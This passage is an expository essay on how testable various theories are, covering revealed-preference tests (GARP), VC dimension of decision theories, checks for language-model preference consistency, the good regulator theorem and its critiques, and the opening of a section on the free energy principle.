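With more goods and more trips, a conflict can involve a long series of bundles. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought the first when she could have afforded the second. It is strictly revealed preferred if the second would have cost less than she spent. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one preference is strict.

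In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that we only need to look for such cycles. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if it fits some utility function for which more is better. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, restate the theorem with a weaker assumption called local nonsatiation: whatever bundle the shopper has, some bundle very close to it would be better. (They call the ban on cycles the strong axiom of revealed preference.)

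To construct the utility function, we look for two numbers for each trip *i*: a utility level *U*ᵢ for the bundle she bought, and a positive number λᵢ for the value of an extra dollar on that trip. For every pair of trips they must satisfy

*U*ⱼ ≤ *U*ᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of bundle *j* at trip *i*'s prices − money spent on trip *i*).

When she buys (1,2) and then (2,1), the expression in brackets is 4 − 5 = −1 in both directions. So *U*₂ would have to be lower than *U*₁, and *U*₁ lower than *U*₂, which is impossible. When she buys (3,1) and then (1,3), the expression is 7 − 5 = 2 in both directions, so we can set both utility levels to 0 and both λs to 1. To get the utility of any other bundle, we put its cost into the right-hand side for each trip and take the smaller result. For *a* apples and *b* loaves, this is the smaller of *a* + 2*b* − 5 and 2*a* + *b* − 5. On the first trip, *a* + 2*b* is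 at most 5 for any bundle she can afford, so none has a utility above 0, and (3,1) has exactly 0. The same is true of (1,3) on the second trip.

A utility function built like this is also concave, which means roughly that extra units never become more valuable as she gets more of them. So any purchases that fit a locally nonsatiated preference also fit a concave utility function, and adding this claim about diminishing returns excludes no further purchases.

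Without the assumption that more is better, the claim would be empty, because a constant utility function would fit any purchases. Even with that assumption, a single purchase can't violate GARP, because we can set each bundle's utility to its cost at that day's prices, which makes any bundle that uses up the budget a best choice. Two purchases can conflict only if the budgets cross. If a shopper spends $5 on the first trip and $10 on the second, at the same prices, she couldn't have afforded the second bundle on the first trip, so her purchases can't violate GARP. People whose incomes grow quickly may satisfy GARP for this reason alone.

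The assumptions can be false. For example, more food isn't better for a shopper with a small fridge. The test also assumes that tastes stay the same between trips, but a shopper who craves bread one week and apples the next may sensibly buy (1,2) and then (2,1).

GARP does not separate agents from all trivial systems. A rock leaves its money unspent, which conflicts with the assumption that more is better. But a program that always spends half its money on each good never violates GARP, because at any prices it maximizes the number of apples times the number of loaves. A program that buys only apples also passes, so a shopper can pass without comparing two bundles.

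### How often a random shopper fails

A shopper who chooses at random may pass the test too. In *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, Bronars (1987) measured a test's power as the probability that a random shopper's purchases violate GARP. This shopper spends the whole budget on every trip, and all ways of dividing it are equally likely.

In the example, the two budget lines cross at 5/3 apples and 5/3 loaves. The random shopper buys anywhere from 0 to 5 apples on the first trip. A violation requires her to buy fewer than 5/3 apples on that trip and fewer than 5/3 loaves on the second, and each has probability one-third. Her choices therefore fail the test one time in nine, the same rate as in the count for whole apples and loaves, and the other eight times they look like those of a perfect maximizer.

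More trips make the test much stronger. If she makes *n* trips on each budget, she violates GARP when at least one purchase on the first budget has fewer than 5/3 apples and at least one on the second has fewer than 5/3 loaves. The probability of this is (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)², which is about 75% for five trips on each budget and 97% for ten.

Prices also affect the test's power, but power alone can mislead. With prices of $1 and $1.10 instead of $1 and $2, two trips catch the random shopper 23% of the time, about twice as often as before, but the violations are much smaller. At the original prices, the shopper who bought (1,2) and then (2,1) spent $5 on the first trip, when the bundle she chose later would have cost $4, so she wasted a fifth of her money. This kind of waste can reach half the budget at the original prices, but no more than about 9% at the closer ones.

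The result also depends on what we mean by random. A shopper who tosses a coin on each trip to choose which good to spend everything on gets caught one time in four on the original budgets. One who aims to spend half her money on each good, and misses by up to 15% of the budget, never gets caught, because a violation requires spending less than a third on apples on the first trip and she always spends at least 35%. Bronars's measure is a useful benchmark, but it doesn't show how well a test would catch someone who is merely careless.

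### Comparing the pass rate with chance

Selten, in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, examines a simple way to correct a pass rate for an easy test. He considers theories that predict that the outcome will fall in a certain subset of the possible outcomes. Their predictive success is

*m* = *r* − *a*,

where *r* is the share of correct predictions and *a*, the area, is the size of the predicted subset relative to all possible outcomes. For GARP, economists usually take the area to be one minus Bronars's power, which is the probability that a random shopper passes.

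Suppose 90% of shoppers pass the test with two trips. The area is 8/9, or about 0.89, so the predictive success is 0.01. Suppose instead that 60% pass the version with ten trips on each budget. The area is about 0.03, so the predictive success is 0.57. The second result supports utility maximization much more strongly, even though fewer people passed. A large group of shoppers choosing at random would have a predictive success of about zero on either test.

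*How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) applies this measure to household survey data, which the working-paper version (2010) describes as a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers. Beatty and Crawford write that when purchases satisfy the conditions for utility maximization, it is hard to know whether economic theory has succeeded or the conditions are so undemanding that almost any purchases would satisfy them. They conclude that accounting for how demanding the conditions are can radically change economists' view of how well the theory performs.

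A score near zero doesn't show that people shop at random, because shoppers who maximize a utility function also score near zero when the area is close to 1. In that case, random choices pass the test almost as often as theirs do. An experimenter can fix this by choosing budgets that make the test harder to pass, but someone studying household records usually can't.

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, instead start from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves randomly. Their statistical test accepts that she approximately maximizes utility only if the data give strong enough evidence against randomness. Undemanding budgets therefore no longer favor the theory, because purchases that a random shopper would often make give little reason to reject randomness.

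### Which parts of a theory can data refute?

No purchases could refute the assumption of concavity by itself. In the 2014 version of their paper, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya generalize from this example by defining the empirical content of a theory as the least restrictive theory that is observationally equivalent to it. We find it by dropping whatever no finite set of observations could contradict.

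A shopper who always prefers the bundle with more apples, and compares the bread only to break ties, has complete and transitive preferences. If the amounts can be any real numbers, no utility function represents these preferences. Yet any finite list of her choices fits a utility function, such as one that gives apples a large enough weight. So the theory that people have utility functions has the same empirical content as the theory that they have complete and transitive preferences.

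The difference between the two theories is a technical condition called separability. It requires a finite or countably infinite list of bundles such that whenever the shopper prefers one bundle to another, some bundle on the list ranks between them or level with one of them. Chambers and Echenique (2016) point out in *Revealed Preference and Model Theory* that to refute this we would have to check every possible list, which we could never finish doing. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) proves that including separability in any theory of preference stated in ordinary first-order logic adds nothing that observations could refute. It also quotes the economist Itzhak Gilboa's view that we accept the condition just so that we can use a certain mathematical model.

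In their main theorem, Chambers and colleagues prove that the remaining content can always be written as a list of axioms, each ruling out a certain finite pattern of observations. For transitivity, the forbidden pattern is that someone weakly prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* but does not weakly prefer *x* to *z*. The ban on revealed-preference cycles needs an infinite list, with axioms for cycles of every length. As a result, no fixed number of purchases is always enough to expose a violation, although each violation involves only finitely many.

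This also explains how the claim that "there is" a utility function can be tested, even though we can't refute it by trying the infinitely many utility functions one at a time. *General revealed preference theory* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya 2017) proves that we often don't need to. Suppose that, if we could observe preferences directly, we could state the theory as axioms about what holds for all bundles, and a mechanical procedure could list those axioms. Then another such list exists that mentions only observable choices, and GARP is such a list. The result doesn't cover every theory. The claim that every man in an infinite population can be matched with exactly one woman has no such translation if we can't observe the matching, because finite data can't establish that one infinite group is larger than the other.

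Whether a theory has content depends on what we can observe as well as on what the theory claims. Suppose we can observe that someone weakly prefers one bundle to another, but can never observe that they don't. Then a person who is indifferent between everything fits any record, so the theory of complete and transitive preferences has no content. The shopping test avoids this problem because buying one bundle when another would have left money over reveals a strict preference.

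Adding an assumption can give a claim content even if the assumption can't be tested by itself. Suppose records can show that a person owns a car but never that someone doesn't. Then no record can refute the claim that everyone in a town owns a car. The claim that no car owner takes the bus can be refuted, but only by finding a car owner on a bus. Together, the claims imply that nobody in the town takes the bus, so any passenger from the town refutes the pair. Chambers and colleagues use an abstract version of this example. Similarly, in the shopping test, the claim that a shopper maximizes some utility function excludes nothing by itself, and the assumption that she prefers more to less implies nothing about her purchases unless we also assume that she acts on that preference.

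The same thing happens in physics. *The Model Theory of Falsification* shows that if we allow any forces, Newtonian mechanics fits every finite set of measurements that some smooth motion of the particles could produce. It becomes easy to refute once we say what the forces are. For instance, three observed positions that don't lie on one line refute the hypothesis that no force acts on a particle.

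### How many questions a theory can survive

A theory that is refutable in principle may still survive a long experiment because the experimenter asked the wrong questions. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, imagine a theorist who wants to convince a skeptical journal editor. The theorist can't tamper with the answers but can choose the questions, each a choice between two options. If the theory could explain every possible set of answers, the experiment could not have refuted it.

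The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a theory is the size of the largest questionnaire that could not refute it, whatever the answers. If an experiment has more questions than that, some set of answers would refute the theory, whichever questions the theorist picked.

The theory that preferences are complete and transitive has an infinite VC dimension when there are infinitely many options. A theorist can ask about apples or bananas, then cherries or dates, never using an option twice, so no answers can form a cycle. Yet the theory is easy to refute with three questions about three fruits. A theorist can also choose a test that GARP can't fail, such as a thousand budgets that never cross.

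Basu and Echenique compare three theories of choice under uncertainty. The options are bets that pay different sums in different states of the world, such as rain or shine. Under expected utility, the person assigns a probability to each state and takes the bet with the higher average payoff. Suppose someone prefers winning $1 if it is sunny to winning $1 if it rains, but prefers winning $1 if it rains to winning $3 if it is sunny. The first choice implies that the person assigns rain a probability of at most 1/2, and the second implies at least 3/4, so the two choices refute the theory.

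The other two theories explain the Ellsberg paradox. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that they think red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse.

- In the max–min model, the person considers a whole set of probability distributions and judges each bet by the worst of them. If the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60, the worst case for black is no winning balls, while red has 30. The worst case for "red or yellow" is 30, while "black or yellow" always has 60. The model therefore predicts both choices.
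- In the Choquet model, the person gives each event a weight, but the weights of separate events don't have to add up as probabilities do. "Black or yellow" can weigh more than black and yellow put together.

This flexibility makes the two models much harder to refute. The table gives the number of questions an experiment needs before it can refute them despite that flexibility.

| Theory | 10 states | 20 states |
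|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 11 | 21 |
| Choquet | more than 250 | more than 180,000 |
| Max–min | no number is enough | no number is enough |

For expected utility, the number grows in proportion to the number of states. For Choquet it grows exponentially, and for max–min it is infinite with three or more states.

These results assume that the person cares only about average money, as each theory defines "average". Allowing any utility function for money would make all three theories harder to refute, while restricting the max–min model to sets of probabilities with a limited number of corners makes its VC dimension finite. Basu and Echenique take their results to show that the more flexible theories need such restrictions before favorable evidence can be convincing. They also warn against judging a theory's flexibility by counting its adjustable numbers, because some models with only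 one have an infinite VC dimension.

The VC dimension also determines whether we can learn someone's preferences from examples. If it is finite, a large enough random sample of choices lets us predict most of the person's other choices, and the sample we need grows in proportion to the dimension. If it is infinite, as it is for max–min preferences with three or more states, no sample size guarantees good predictions, even if the model fits all the past choices.

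### Putting the questions to a language model

A researcher can give these tests to a language model, a program that continues text, by describing the prices and asking what it would buy. We would learn little from a perfect score alone, because a model that answers "half on each" to every question satisfies GARP whatever the prices are, just as the simple program did. The researcher should therefore also report how a random shopper and a few fixed rules would score on the same budgets.

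For choices between pairs of outcomes, the baseline is easy to calculate. As with the three fruits, two of the eight possible patterns are circular, so random choices produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes. A model with cycles in 20% of triples is hardly more consistent than that. But random choices would produce a complete ranking of ten outcomes only about once in ten million attempts, so a model reported to have failed a test that requires such a ranking could still be almost perfectly consistent.

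The order of the options can also produce false consistency. If the prompt always lists them alphabetically, the choices of a model that always picks the first option will form a transitive ranking from A to Z. Asking each question in both orders exposes this, because the model's choice then reverses on every pair.

Some researchers may prefer to fit a utility function that allows for chance in the answers. Fitting produces utilities even for an agent that answers by tossing a coin, so it makes sense to leave some comparisons out of the fit and check whether the utilities predict them. For the coin-tossing agent, the predictions will be right about half the time.

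A model might also rank outcomes consistently under one wording but rank them differently under another. The researcher has to decide before looking at the answers whether the wording counts as part of the outcome, because otherwise they could use a change of wording to excuse any contradiction.

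## The claim that every good regulator models its system

A well-known claim from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, holds that every good regulator must be a model of the system it controls. A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They concluded that someone designing air traffic control has to build a model of the traffic, which people had previously regarded as one option among several, and that the brain must model its environment.

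Many researchers have taken the title literally. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who cite the theorem as support for internal models. In one case, "internal model" means something that can simulate possible futures. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI systems that use a compressed representation of their surroundings.

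### The theorem and its proof

In Conant and Ashby's setup, disturbances *D* affect the state *S* of a system. The regulator takes an action *R*, and *S* and *R* together determine an outcome *Z*. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances include the wind and the bird's angle of approach, the state covers the movements of the bird and the gun, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

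We might expect a good regulator to be one that always produces a good outcome. Conant and Ashby discuss this definition but use a different one in the theorem. They count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*).

It is 0 if the outcome is certain, 1 bit for two equally likely outcomes, and about 1.58 bits for three.

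The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator takes the same action *h*(*s*) whenever the system is in state *s*. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because *h* maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

The table gives the temperature in degrees Celsius in two buildings for each kind of weather and each action. The three kinds of weather are equally likely.

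| Action | Greenhouse, cold day | Greenhouse, mild day | Greenhouse, hot day | Cellar, cold day | Cellar, mild day | Cellar, hot day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 20 | 25 | 30 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Off | 15 | 20 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cool | 10 | 15 | 20 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

In the greenhouse, the best regulator heats on cold days, stays off on mild days and cools on hot days. The temperature is then always 20 degrees, so its entropy is 0. Anyone who watches this regulator can tell what the weather is, so its actions seem to mirror the weather.

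If the regulator tosses a coin on mild days to choose between "off" and "heat", the temperature is 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and 25 degrees with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Moving probability from one outcome to another that is at least as likely always lowers the entropy. The main step of the proof follows from this: in any given state, an optimal regulator never randomizes between actions that lead to different outcomes.

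An optimal regulator may still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex and replace the random choice with a fixed one, so the regulator's action becomes a function of the state. Thobani objects that a regulator without randomness isn't always simpler to design.

### A cellar that needs no regulating

In the cellar, the best regulator always stays off, because the temperature is then 12 degrees in any weather. No other policy gives an entropy of 0. "Always off" is a constant function of the weather, so this regulator also counts as a model, even though we could learn nothing about the weather by watching it.

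Thobani gives a similar example. A golf green slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the hole's location.

The cellar also shows why low entropy is a strange measure of success. Someone who works there might prefer to keep the heating on, which gives a comfortable 16 to 18 degrees. But the temperature then varies with the weather, so by the theorem's measure this policy is worse than the one that keeps the cellar at a constant 12 degrees. If we instead define the outcome as "comfortable" or "uncomfortable", heating every day gives an entropy of 0, but so does making the cellar uncomfortable every day.

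With three kinds of weather and three actions, there are 27 deterministic policies. All 27 are functions from weather to action, so calling a regulator a model in this sense excludes only random policies. The theorem's premise, that the regulator achieves the lowest entropy, already excludes 26 of the 27 in each building, and calling the remaining policy a model excludes nothing more.

In the trivial-system check, a rock qualifies as a good regulator. It has only one available action, so no other policy open to it could give a lower entropy. It is therefore the simplest optimal regulator of any system around it, and the claim implies that it models every such system.

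An ordinary thermostat does worse. It measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome, rather than the weather. If it is 5 degrees outside all day, the heater still switches on and off, so its action isn't a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it inferior because the temperature has to drift before the regulator responds, so the entropy can't fall to 0.

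We can turn the thermostat into a model by changing what counts as the system's state. The thermostat's action depends only on the room temperature and whether the heater is already on, so if the state includes both, the action is a function of the state. The claim therefore also has trouble with the relabeling check. Conant and Ashby admit that it might seem possible to make almost any assertion true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions. They start with a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral, which is clearly a model, and move on to a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and then to a subway map, without finding a natural boundary between models and other things.

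### What Baez and Wentworth objected to

The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck trying to read the paper. He complained that it used basic notation in nonstandard ways and didn't clearly state the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion. He guessed the core of the theorem and stated his own version.

John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, considered Conant and Ashby's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2021), he pointed out that they switch problems partway through. They first describe a regulator that gets information about the disturbances, but in the proof the regulator sees the system's state directly. A device that just copies the state it sees would then be a model. Modeling usually means working out a hidden state from incomplete evidence, which is harder.

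He also objected that the proof concerns only the regulator's outward behavior. At most it shows that the regulator acts as if it first works out the state and then responds to it, not that anything inside the regulator represents the state.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit both critics with noticing that the word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is wrong. The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge in their comments on the proof that some optimal regulators are not models.

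### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth repairs the theorem in three steps. In the first, the regulator sees an observation *X* instead of the state *S*, and could work out the state exactly from *X*. Different observations may imply the same state, as when one thermometer reads in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. The simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way, so its action is still a function of the state. This excludes a regulator whose action depends on the choice of units, but it doesn't require the regulator to work out the state internally.

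In the second step, Wentworth replaces low entropy with high expected utility and lets the observation leave some doubt about the state. The posterior distribution gives the probability of each possible state given the observation. If two observations lead to the same posterior, they pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator takes the same action after both. Its action is therefore a function of the posterior, though a regulator that always takes the same action can still meet this condition.

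Replacing entropy with expected utility makes the argument easier, because the best action after one observation no longer depends on what the regulator does after others. With entropy, it can depend on them, because the best outcome to aim for on a mild day may be whichever is already common on other days. Wentworth was unsure whether this step of the argument would work with entropy.

The third step adds a memory and more than one task. The regulator sees *X*, stores something in a memory *M*, and loses access to *X*. Later it receives a second input *Y*, which specifies its task, and it has to choose its action using only *M* and *Y*.

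Suppose a controller protects a garden from frost. In the morning it receives one of four signals. Two of them, from different instruments, mean a 10% chance of frost that night, and the others mean 40% and 80%. In the evening it learns whether the garden contains shrubs or seedlings and decides whether to cover them. Covering costs $1. Frost does $2 of damage to uncovered shrubs and $4 to uncovered seedlings. So shrubs are worth covering if the chance of frost is above 50%, and seedlings if it is above 25%.

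If the garden contained only shrubs, the memory would need two states, "cover" and "don't cover". With seedlings as well, it needs three, because the controller should cover neither kind of plant after a 10% signal, only seedlings after the 40% signal, and either kind after the 80% signal. The controller doesn't need to remember which instrument gave a 10% signal, so the smallest sufficient memory has one state for each posterior.

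Wentworth's theorem generalizes this example. If two signals lead to the same posterior, the best action is the same in every task, so the smallest memory stores the same thing for both. If they lead to different posteriors, he assumes that some task requires different actions, so the memory must store different things. The memory therefore matches the posterior one-to-one. To simplify the proof, he also assumes only one best strategy exists.

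Each condition excludes something that would otherwise break the match.

| Condition | What it excludes in the garden |
|---|---|
| The controller acts optimally in every task | A controller that never covers anything |
| The memory holds as little information as possible | A controller that remembers which instrument gave the signal |
| For any two different posteriors, some task calls for different actions | A garden with only shrubs |
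| The controller can't see the signal again | A controller that checks the instruments in the evening and needs no memory |
| The signal matters to the tasks only because of what it reveals about the weather | A task that asks which instrument gave the signal |

This version passes the trivial-system check for rocks, because a rock has only one action and so no task could call for different actions. But a table with six entries, one for each combination of three memory states and two tasks, satisfies every condition, so the theorem doesn't require anything more like thinking than looking up an entry in a table.

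The relabeling check shows that the memory can "hold the posterior" here without revealing the probabilities of 10%, 40% and 80%, since we could just as well call its three states A, B and C. The same memory and actions would have been optimal if the signals had meant 5%, 30% and 90%. We can learn more about the probabilities from the actions. A controller that covers seedlings but not shrubs is acting as if the chance of frost were between 25% and 50%. Tasks with other costs would narrow this range.

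The conditions are demanding, and the first two have to hold exactly. If we allow the controller to do slightly worse than the optimum, it could treat the 40% signal like the 80% signal and cover the shrubs, at a cost of $1 instead of an expected $0.80. It would then need one fewer memory state but lose an average of 20 cents on nights with the 40% signal, and its memory would no longer match the posterior. In a neural network, *X* could be the training data, *M* the trained weights and *Y* a new question. But such networks are rarely exactly optimal, and their weights often store more than the tasks require. Applying the theorem to them would take a version that allows for both suboptimal performance and excess memory.

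### Beliefs that an observer can assign

Virgo and colleagues instead ask when an observer can consistently describe a regulator as having beliefs about its environment. They prove that an observer can do so for every good regulator, without requiring Wentworth's conditions on memory and tasks.

A thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree a minute while the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off. The sensor reads "low" at 19 degrees or below, "fine" at 20, and "high" at 21 or above. The thermostat switches the heater on after "low", switches it off after "high", and leaves it as it is after "fine".

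The observer first chooses a good set, which contains the combinations of device state and environment state that count as success. Here it contains every combination with a temperature from 19 to 21 degrees. A system can start in the good set and then leave it. If the room is at 21 degrees and the heater is on, the room will be at 22 degrees a minute later.

We therefore look for a regulating set, which is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues call any set that the system never leaves once inside "forward-closed". The thermostat has a regulating set of four combinations that repeat in a cycle: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, off at 20, and back to on at 19. The definition of a good regulator requires only that such a set exist.

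We use the regulating set to assign beliefs to the thermostat. When the heater is on, the only temperatures in the set are 19 and 20, so we say the thermostat believes the temperature is 19 or 20. When the heater is off, we say it believes the temperature is 20 or 21.

These beliefs also have to change sensibly. Suppose the heater is on, and the belief assigned to that state is that the temperature is 19 or 20 degrees. A minute later it should be 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads "high", the temperature must be 21. The thermostat switches off, and the belief assigned to that state allows 21. If the sensor reads "fine", the temperature must be 20. The thermostat stays on, so the assigned belief is still "19 or 20", although a perfect reasoner would be certain that it is 20. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to become vaguer in this way, but not to rule out anything that the earlier belief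 and the new evidence leave open. They call an assignment that meets this requirement a consistent belief map.

The proof takes three short steps.

1. A set is forward-closed if each combination in it leads to another one in it. For the beliefs, this means that if the current belief allows the current temperature, the next belief allows the next temperature. This is the same as the consistency requirement.
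2. The set is non-empty if and only if the device has at least one state whose belief allows some state of the environment.
3. The set lies inside the good set if and only if every belief implies that the goal is met.

So a device is a good regulator exactly when we can assign it consistent beliefs that always imply success. Both descriptions exclude the same devices, so the theorem gives us a new way to describe successful regulation without narrowing down which devices succeed.

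Deleting the premise that the device regulates confirms this. For any device in any environment, the set of all possible combinations of their states is forward-closed, because no transition can leave it. Whatever state the device is in, the corresponding belief is that the environment could be in any state. This belief is always consistent and never wrong, so we can assign a consistent model to every device, including one that regulates nothing.

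Virgo and colleagues note that their definitions treat agent and environment alike, apart from a technical choice about the order of events. With small changes, we could describe the room as the regulator. At 19 degrees the room would then "believe" that the heater is on, at 21 degrees that it is off, and at 20 degrees that it could be either. They accept that the observer decides which side to treat as the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. The description still depends on real dynamics, since the heater is on whenever this room is at 19 degrees in the cycle.

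### Doorstops, clocks and detectives

Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop. The doorstop has only one state, so we can assign it only one belief, which never changes. If it holds the door open, the belief is that the door is open. They call this model trivial because the belief doesn't depend in any interesting way on the doorstop's state. A doorstop forgotten in a drawer also has a model in the wider sense, since we can say it believes the door is either open or shut.

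Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects until only the culprit is left. Here the theorem's model should reflect what the detective knows and change as the clues come in. They attribute the difference to the detective being highly "intertwined" with the environment, solving the case through complicated feedback between what is in the detective's head and what happens outside. They expect many systems to lie between the two, but leave a precise definition of "intertwined" for later.

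One simple definition requires the belief to differ between the device's states. This excludes the doorstop and admits the thermostat, but it also admits two clocks that have no connection with each other. If the clocks agree at the start, they continue to agree, so the combinations in which they agree form a forward-closed set. We can then say that the first clock always knows what the second one shows. But the combinations in which the second clock is three hours ahead are also forward-closed, and they give the first clock a completely different set of consistent beliefs. Its beliefs depend on whether we count agreement or a three-hour difference as success.

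A better definition would therefore have to require some influence between the device and its environment. We could ask, for example, whether the device would still succeed if we cut the wire from its sensor. The doorstop has no sensor, and the clocks would keep agreeing. The thermostat would fail, because the heater would stay on or off permanently. This test distinguishes the thermostat from the doorstop, but it excludes a device that only needs to observe its environment once and can predict everything afterwards.

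### The internal model principle

Engineers have a related result called the internal model principle. Its usual slogan, according to *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation posted on the Alignment Forum, is that a feedback regulator must contain a changing model of its environment. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues set out the assumptions behind one version.

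An environment evolves by itself and disturbs a plant, the thing engineers want to control, while a controller acts on the plant. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there. Once it does, the controller's next state depends only on its current one. Under these assumptions, the controller models the whole system, in the sense that its states are a simplified version of the system's states and change in step with them. To conclude that it models the environment alone, we must also assume that each state of the environment eventually corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system.

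Baltieri and colleagues find this last assumption hard to motivate. They also consider it a strong assumption that the controller runs by itself, because a controller that has to keep a noisy system within a margin of error must keep reacting to the noise. The thermostat in the example violates this assumption even without noise, because after a minute with the heater on, whether the heater stays on depends on the temperature.

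A controller with only one state easily satisfies the assumption. If the system reaches its target anyway, this controller is a model of the system, because we can map every state of the system to the controller's single state. Baltieri and colleagues explicitly allow trivial models, in which the controller and the system don't interact and we learn nothing about one by knowing the other.

They also prove that whenever a controller has a model in this sense, an observer can interpret the controller as updating beliefs about the outside world. These beliefs change over time but not in response to new observations, much like the beliefs we assigned to the clock. Virgo and colleagues' later theorem allows beliefs that respond to observations, so that theorem also covers thermostats and detectives.

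Thobani examines a version of the principle that rules out constant controllers by also assuming that the sequence of controller states reveals where the environment started. Each state of the environment then corresponds to a different state of the controller. Thobani argues that this version is still too permissive, because it applies to a bicycle's suspension spring, which doesn't seem to model the road. Each height of the ground under the wheel gives the spring a different length. When the ground is level, the bike stays level and the spring keeps its length, which counts as perfect regulation by a controller that runs by itself.

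Thobani proposes that a model should make predictions that represent things in the target system and that the agent can use to guide its behavior. This would exclude the spring, but we would then need to say what makes something a prediction and how to tell whether an agent is using it.

### Are trivial models a virtue?

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple artificial agents that seem to do their tasks without any model. These look like counterexamples to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. Virgo and colleagues reply that such agents do have models, though the models may be trivial. They argue that any theorem about every good regulator has to cover regulators as simple as a doorstop as well as those as complex as a detective, and that theirs does so by letting models be more or less trivial.

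This is a good defense of the theorem as mathematics. It avoids assumptions that real regulators may violate, and it gives a uniform way to work out which beliefs fit a particular device. Conant and Ashby thought that designers of regulators had to start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject this conclusion because the model may be trivial.

But it is a poor defense of the original claim. The artificial creatures were evidence that successful regulation doesn't require a model in the ordinary sense. They no longer contradict the claim because "model" now covers a doorstop's unchanging belief. By Popper's standard, this is a new theory that rules out less than the old one. It can show that brains contain models only in a sense that also applies to doorstops.

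Evidence about how a particular brain regulates has to come from studying that brain. In an example from Conant and Ashby, a cow produces more heat when its blood cools, but if we blow ice-cold air past it, its brain temperature rises without falling first. Its nervous system has sensed the cold at the skin and responded before the blood could cool. This shows that the cow does not only correct errors after they occur, whereas the theorem, by Conant and Ashby's account, applies whether a regulator acts before or after an error.

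## The claim that everything that persists minimizes free energy

The free energy principle applies to many more systems than the good regulator theorem does. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it as an account of the brain, then extended it to anything that keeps its form over time. On the usual reading, whatever persists behaves as if it infers the causes of its inputs and acts to keep those inputs unsurprising. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston (2019) describes the result as an attempt, partly tongue in cheek, at a theory of every "thing".

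"Free energy" here isn't the quantity physicists measure, as *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) notes. Variational free energy is the sum of two terms:

*F* = surprisal of the inputs + mismatch between a belief and the correct probabilities.

An input's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. Free energy is surprisal plus a term for the mismatch between a system's belief and the correct probability given the input. This term is never negative, so free energy is never below surprisal. Suppose hot and cold days are equally likely, and a sensor reads "warm" on three-quarters of hot days and a quarter of cold days. A "warm" reading has probability 1/2, so its surprisal is 1 bit. After this reading, the correct probability of a hot day is 75%. A system that believes 75% has a free energy of 1 bit. One that still believes 50% has a free energy of 1.21 bits, because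 the mismatch adds 0.21. A system can lower its free energy by improving its belief or by acting to get more probable readings. Machine learning researchers use the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it the ELBO, as *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) explains.

### From a boundary to a belief

Friston's 2019 argument has five main steps.

1. A system changes according to fixed laws plus random fluctuations. It eventually reaches a steady state, in which every condition it can be in has a fixed long-run probability.
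2. A thing has internal states, and a boundary called a Markov blanket separates them from the external states. Once we know the state of the blanket, the internal states tell us nothing more about the external ones. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the inside doesn't influence, and active states, which the outside doesn't influence.
3. Apart from fluctuations, and from circular motion that leaves probabilities unchanged, the internal and active states move toward more probable conditions. They therefore appear to reduce surprisal.
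4. For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. We pair the two and call the distribution the belief that the internal state encodes.
5. This belief is correct by definition, so the mismatch is zero and free energy equals surprisal. Whatever reduces one reduces the other.

Friston admits that one could read the last step as a mathematical "sleight of hand". He then turns to a version with approximate beliefs, which he finds more interesting because researchers can use it to build simulations.

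### A stone's beliefs about the weather

We can apply this construction to a stone lying outdoors. Suppose heat flows between the air and the stone's surface, and between the surface and the core, at a rate equal to the temperature difference. The air also drifts back to its average temperature at the same rate per degree, and all three temperatures undergo independent random fluctuations of equal strength.

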